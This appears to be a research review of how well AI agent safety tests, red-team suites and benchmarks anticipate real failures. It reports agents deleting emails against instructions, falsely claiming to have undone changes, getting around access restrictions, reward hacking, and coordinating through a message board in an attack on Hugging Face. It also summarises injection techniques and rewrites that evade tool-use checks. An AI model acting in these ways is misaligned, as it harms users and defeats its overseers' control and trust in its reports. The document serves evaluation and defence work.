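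ROGUE-AI built 108 replications of 96 incidents. The five models it tested caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and in at most 1% of control runs. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). ROGUE-AI's headline reproduction rate of 89% is less informative about current models because it also counts 23 replications in which only older or weaker models caused harm and 16 that worked only after the builders revised them, for example by allowing more turns or restoring a detail of the product.

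The table gives the percentage of incident runs that ended in harm, with the number of replications in brackets.

| Model | No attacker (48) | Any attacker (60) | Untrusted instructions (43) | Untrusted components (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20 | 16 | 7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24 | 26 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31 | 32 | 22 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29 | 37 | 28 | 67 |

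All five models did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, as Wang and colleagues emphasise. But three of the five did more harm with an attacker than without one when the count also includes attacks through tools and packages that were malicious or changed after the user approved them. A suite that tests only prompt injection would miss both those attacks and the harm done without an attacker.

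Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explain only 2%. A suite's results therefore depend far more on the choice of scenarios than on the choice of model, at least among these five models, and are sensitive to how each scenario is built. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records, the original and rebuilt versions agreed in only six cases on whether the incident repeated.

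These rates don't measure how likely a product is to fail. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications, all involving destructive actions, in two products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all in the same replication, where the agent copied placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals. The other nine reported accidents didn't recur. The same models did about equally well in ROGUE-AI's own test program, so the products' safeguards don't explain the low rate.

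### Making a hazard too obvious

A suite can include the right hazard and still not provoke the failure. Wang and colleagues took replications in which a model had usually caused harm and added a note after each tool's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs when the note stated both the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests would delete the production database), and in 58% of runs when the note stated only the hazard. With a note of equal length that didn't mention the hazard, all five models still caused harm in at least 83% of runs.

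Agents in the benchmark with the spa booking were likewise safer when the request stated the danger. A probe that clearly labels a production database could therefore prevent the failure it is supposed to detect. In real incidents, agents often had to infer the danger from a file path or an unfamiliar unit of currency.

Some reported failures also occur only under conditions that few suites create. In one case, a user had told the assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but not to delete any itself. When OpenClaw summarised its conversation to save space, the summary left out this instruction, and the assistant went on to delete over 200 emails. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found none that tests for this loss of instructions. A probe for this failure would have to run long enough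 for the agent to summarise its conversation.

In another case, in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in security tests that it meant to isolate from one another. Some had impossible tasks and looked for help. One opened a message board, which about 1,200 agents used. 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

ROGUE-AI rebuilt the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. A suite that tests one agent at a time cannot reproduce this failure. The replication stops before the attack, so it shows how the agents began to coordinate but not how they escaped their test environments.

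### Failures that users report

Both incident collections favour events that somebody thought worth publicising. To find more ordinary failures, Al Hasan and Biswas searched the pages where users of 13 coding models and tools report problems for *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026). Three language models screened 16,586 reports and selected 789, and people confirmed 547 of those as safety failures. Al Hasan and Biswas also searched 22 academic venues and kept 185 papers on failures of AI-written code. The table compares how often several kinds of failure appeared in each collection. One report can count in several rows.

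| Failure | User reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destroying code, data or system files | 134 | 0 |
| Getting around an access restriction | 100 | 0 |
| Losing track of earlier work or constraints | 89 | 1 |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Importing a software package that doesn't exist | 1 | 6 |

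In one case, a developer told an agent to add code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent falsely said that it had undone the change. A probe for this failure would need an oracle that compares the files before and after the agent's run, because the agent's account was wrong.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. More than 65% arose during bug fixing, setup or configuration, so probe writers could start with realistic versions of those tasks. Some harms appear only later. One agent set up an oversized database, and the developer discovered the mistake six months later from a $2,400 bill.

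The comparison with papers probably overstates how much researchers have neglected. The search included only papers published by December 2025 that mainly studied code generation, which leaves out much of the work on agents described in earlier sections. User reports are also incomplete, because people can't report data theft they never noticed and companies often ask security researchers to disclose vulnerabilities privately.

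### Techniques that attackers choose

To anticipate deliberate attacks, a suite should also use techniques that attackers would choose. The public competition LLMail-Inject gives some evidence of what these are. Contestants tried to get planted instructions past the defences of a simulated email assistant, and could revise failed attacks. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 of the submissions using their taxonomy and compared them with attack templates from curated benchmarks.

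Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition's attacks but only 5% of the benchmarks' templates. Structural spoofing appeared in 76% of the attacks and 35% of the templates, and social engineering in 67% and 29%. On this evidence, obfuscation is AgentDojo's clearest gap, because its templates already use spoofing and social engineering heavily.

Only about 2% of distinct submissions to the competition achieved their goal, so it shows what people tried rather than what worked. Contestants facing filters had a reason to disguise their text, but attackers of an undefended agent may not bother. Among thirteen publicly disclosed attacks that Damianakis and Psounis also examined, only one used obfuscation in its main form, and many relied on how the text reached the agent or appeared on screen. A red team should therefore add obfuscated attacks when its agent has a text filter, and vary the delivery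 route as well as the wording.

### Whether benchmarks rank agents alike

If suites measured the same underlying safety, they should rank agents roughly the same way. Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The table gives some of the results as the percentage of unsafe outcomes on each benchmark.

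| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. To summarise the agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. For m benchmarks and n models without ties,

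W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if every benchmark gives the same order. Four unrelated rankings give an average of 0.25, and the study reports W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the eleven models with complete results. It found no evidence that the benchmarks agree.

A test of harmful requests and a test of prompt injection can disagree without either being defective, because an agent can refuse harmful requests from users and still follow instructions planted in an email. Comparing the two injection benchmarks is fairer, but InjecAgent can hardly rank these models because ten of the twelve scored zero on its 50 cases, even in its harder setting.

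The AgentDojo scores also need checking. They imply that every planted instruction succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although these models resisted every attack in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus a "security" score, and a reversed scale would explain the pattern. They defend the scores by showing that most of AgentDojo's workspaces rank the models similarly, but the rankings would be just as similar if the scale were reversed in every workspace.

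The mistake, if there was one, would greatly affect W. W is about 0.19 when calculated from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank and the formula adjusted for ties. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to about 0.56, with Grok 4.20 last on all four benchmarks. Until someone confirms the direction of the scale, the study is weak evidence that benchmarks contradict one another. Either way, it supports the narrower conclusion that a score on one benchmark shouldn't be taken as a measure of an agent's safety in general.

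Even if the benchmarks agreed perfectly on how to rank agents, the ranking could be wrong. Most of the 40 benchmarks use similar simulated environments, so they could all rank highly the agents that behave well there but badly elsewhere. Li and colleagues observe that nobody has validated the results of these benchmarks against incidents from real deployments.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

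The first section gave examples of defences that stopped fixed attacks but not adaptive ones. Damianakis and Psounis summarise two more studies. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attackers who adapted to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. In another study, attackers with access to the models' internals succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences tested.

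According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers attacked the twelve defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration. These attacks take far more effort than sending a fixed list of emails, so the results show only that the original measurements don't apply to determined attackers, not that they were wrong.

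ROGUE-AI includes a smaller test of the same kind. Checks on an agent's tool use, such as lists of forbidden addresses, kept harm to 5 of 144 runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the scenarios to get around the checks, harm occurred in 30 of 69 runs. In one rewritten scenario, the data was at a web address that wasn't on the forbidden list.

Adaptive tests are better than fixed ones for finding out what an attacker could achieve, but nobody can use their success rates to predict the number of incidents without knowing how often and how hard attackers try. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a real attacker seldom knows the user's exact task and risks discovery with each failed attempt. An office assistant that fails against an adaptive attacker in half of all test scenarios might go months without an attack once deployed.

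### Forecasting rates in real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, points out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm people suffer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found uncertainty among them about how to make results apply outside the test.

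Direct comparisons of predicted and actual rates require data that few people outside AI companies have. The best available comparison comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proceeded as follows:

1. They drew a random sample of real conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user's message.
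2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Grading models counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and these rates served as the forecast.
4. After the new model's release, the same graders examined its real conversations.

OpenAI says it can check its forecasts by repeating the measurements on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the predictions used in the main analysis before they saw the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

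They compared the simulation's forecasts with those from a suite of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Many red teams build their suites in a similar way. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

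This is the most direct evidence so far that a suite of past failures can be a poor guide to changes in a model's behavior in real use. Difficult prompts over-represent rare situations by design, so a new model can improve on them while getting worse at something common. Such a suite may still be good at finding faults.

The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better on 8. The simulation therefore seems most useful for detecting large changes, but a team can't know in advance which rates will change.

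Across releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast would probably have given a strong correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. They attributed most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including in how tools behaved. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

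Every step an agent takes after a tool call depends on the tool's output. The main forecasts each covered a single reply and excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from developers' own applications, so they are much better evidence about chat than about agents. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools in internal agent deployments, but they have not yet compared forecast and actual failure rates across many agents.

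The comparison also uses the same graders before and after release, which makes sense for detecting changes. But if the graders miss a kind of deception both times, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see production conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried using WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead, and found that the resulting forecasts were weaker but still informative. A red team for an office assistant could similarly start from logs released by other companies, though it would still need the assistant's actual tools and permissions.

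### What incident counts leave out

Incident records are a selected sample and rarely include the number of runs that ended safely. Suppose office assistants handle a million ordinary tasks, and 62 end in reported harm. Attackers plant instructions in another 1,000 tasks, and two end in reported harm. Ordinary tasks account for nearly all the incidents, but the rate of reported harm is 0.2% for attacked tasks and about 0.006% for ordinary ones. A count of incidents could justify adding probes for accidents, but it would not show that prompt injection is unimportant.

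The sample also depends on who publishes. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 24% of the records in which a generative system acted involved real harm. Removing the largest source, a security researcher's website, raises that share to 31%, and removing the ten largest raises it to 40%. They therefore do not estimate failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

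ROGUE-AI partly addresses the problem of missing denominators because it counts safe runs as well as harmful ones. But its rates apply only once the agent has met a hazard, so they don't show how often, for example, a user's test suite shares a database with a live site.

A red team hired to test prompt injection may fairly leave accidents out of its remit, but its clean report then doesn't show that the agent is safe to release. Somebody still has to test for accidents, and that work overlaps with testing for attacks. In ROGUE-AI, requiring a simulated user's confirmation prevented all harm in 135 runs, some with attackers and some without. However, nobody tried to trick the simulated user, and real users may approve a harmful action.

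### Failures that testing prevented

A suite can also look worse than it is because developers fix what it finds. Suppose an agent has 100 faults. The suite finds 80, and the developers repair 72 of those before release. That leaves 28 faults: 8 that the suite found and 20 that it missed. If each causes one incident, a reviewer who looks only at the incidents will conclude that the suite anticipated 29% of the agent's failures, even though it found 80% of the original faults.

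ROGUE-AI reports results that fit this explanation. It rebuilt twelve publicly known injection attacks on released products, and in the main runs the five current models caused harm in 2 of 180 attempts. After the researchers revised eight of these replications, five succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. Developers have probably made newer models better at resisting such attacks. But nobody has shown that red-team suites led to the improvement, and some replications may leave out conditions that the original attack needed.

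Fixes also make retired probes look obsolete. If the office assistant's team repairs the fault behind the Norvik Print payment, the invoice probe will pass from then on, and the absence of later incidents will partly reflect the probe's success in exposing the fault. To credit the suite, the team needs a record of the faults it found before the repairs, the version of the assistant it tested and the faults that remained at release.

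### A study that would settle the question

There appears to be no published study that scored agents' probe suites for adequacy before release and then followed the agents to see which failed. Such a study would need to cover many releases, preferably from several companies, because one suite and one agent give only a single comparison. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before each release, freeze the suite and record its exercised coverage, its mutation score for removed safeguards, and its cost in model calls. Researchers should also record what the suite found and what the developers repaired.
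2. After release, measure failures in a random sample of real runs, and count the total number of runs. People who don't know the adequacy scores should check the flagged runs and some unflagged ones.
3. Collect reported incidents separately, since a random sample may miss rare but serious ones. Rebuild each incident with a matched control, then run the frozen suite against the released version to see whether it exposes the same fault.
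4. For each fault the suite didn't expose, find out whether its probes never reached the fault, reached it without triggering a failure, or triggered a failure that the oracle missed.

For failures in the random sample, a simple model of the results is

ln E(Yᵢ) = ln Nᵢ + a + b sᵢ + c ln rᵢ + d ln mᵢ,

where Yᵢ is the number of failures found in Nᵢ sampled runs of release i, sᵢ is the adequacy score, rᵢ is the previous release's failure rate, and mᵢ is the cost of testing. A negative b would mean that a higher score predicts fewer failures, even among releases with similar histories and testing budgets. The previous rate belongs in the model because it was hard to beat in OpenAI's study. To show that the score is useful in practice, the model should also forecast later releases better than it does with the score removed.

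A negative b might still arise because careful companies both score well on adequacy and limit their agents' permissions. Random assignment would separate this explanation from an effect of adequacy itself. Each release could receive the same extra testing budget, randomly assigned to either probes that fill gaps in coverage or probes drawn at random. Developers would repair any faults found with either set, so nobody would have to release an agent with a fault the study had discovered.

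The study would have to be large. Suppose agents fail once in 10,000 runs after random testing and half as often after testing guided by coverage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 490,000 runs in each group, which would produce about 49 failures in one group and 25 in the other. Differences between companies and tasks would raise the number of runs further. An automatic oracle could examine most of the runs, but people would have to measure how many failures it missed.

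Attacks would need a separate analysis. They may arrive in bursts, and attackers may avoid the weaknesses a company has tested or never reveal that they succeeded.

A cheaper study could begin now with the incidents that ROGUE-AI has rebuilt. Researchers would score suites that existed before each incident, run them with equal budgets on agents that contain the reported hazard, and check whether higher-scoring suites expose more of the later failures. They would need to adapt the probes to the rebuilt environments without using knowledge of the incident, perhaps by giving that job to people who hadn't read the reports. They would also need to check whether the agents can already identify the incidents. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, the models identified the right incident for 12 of the 108 replications.
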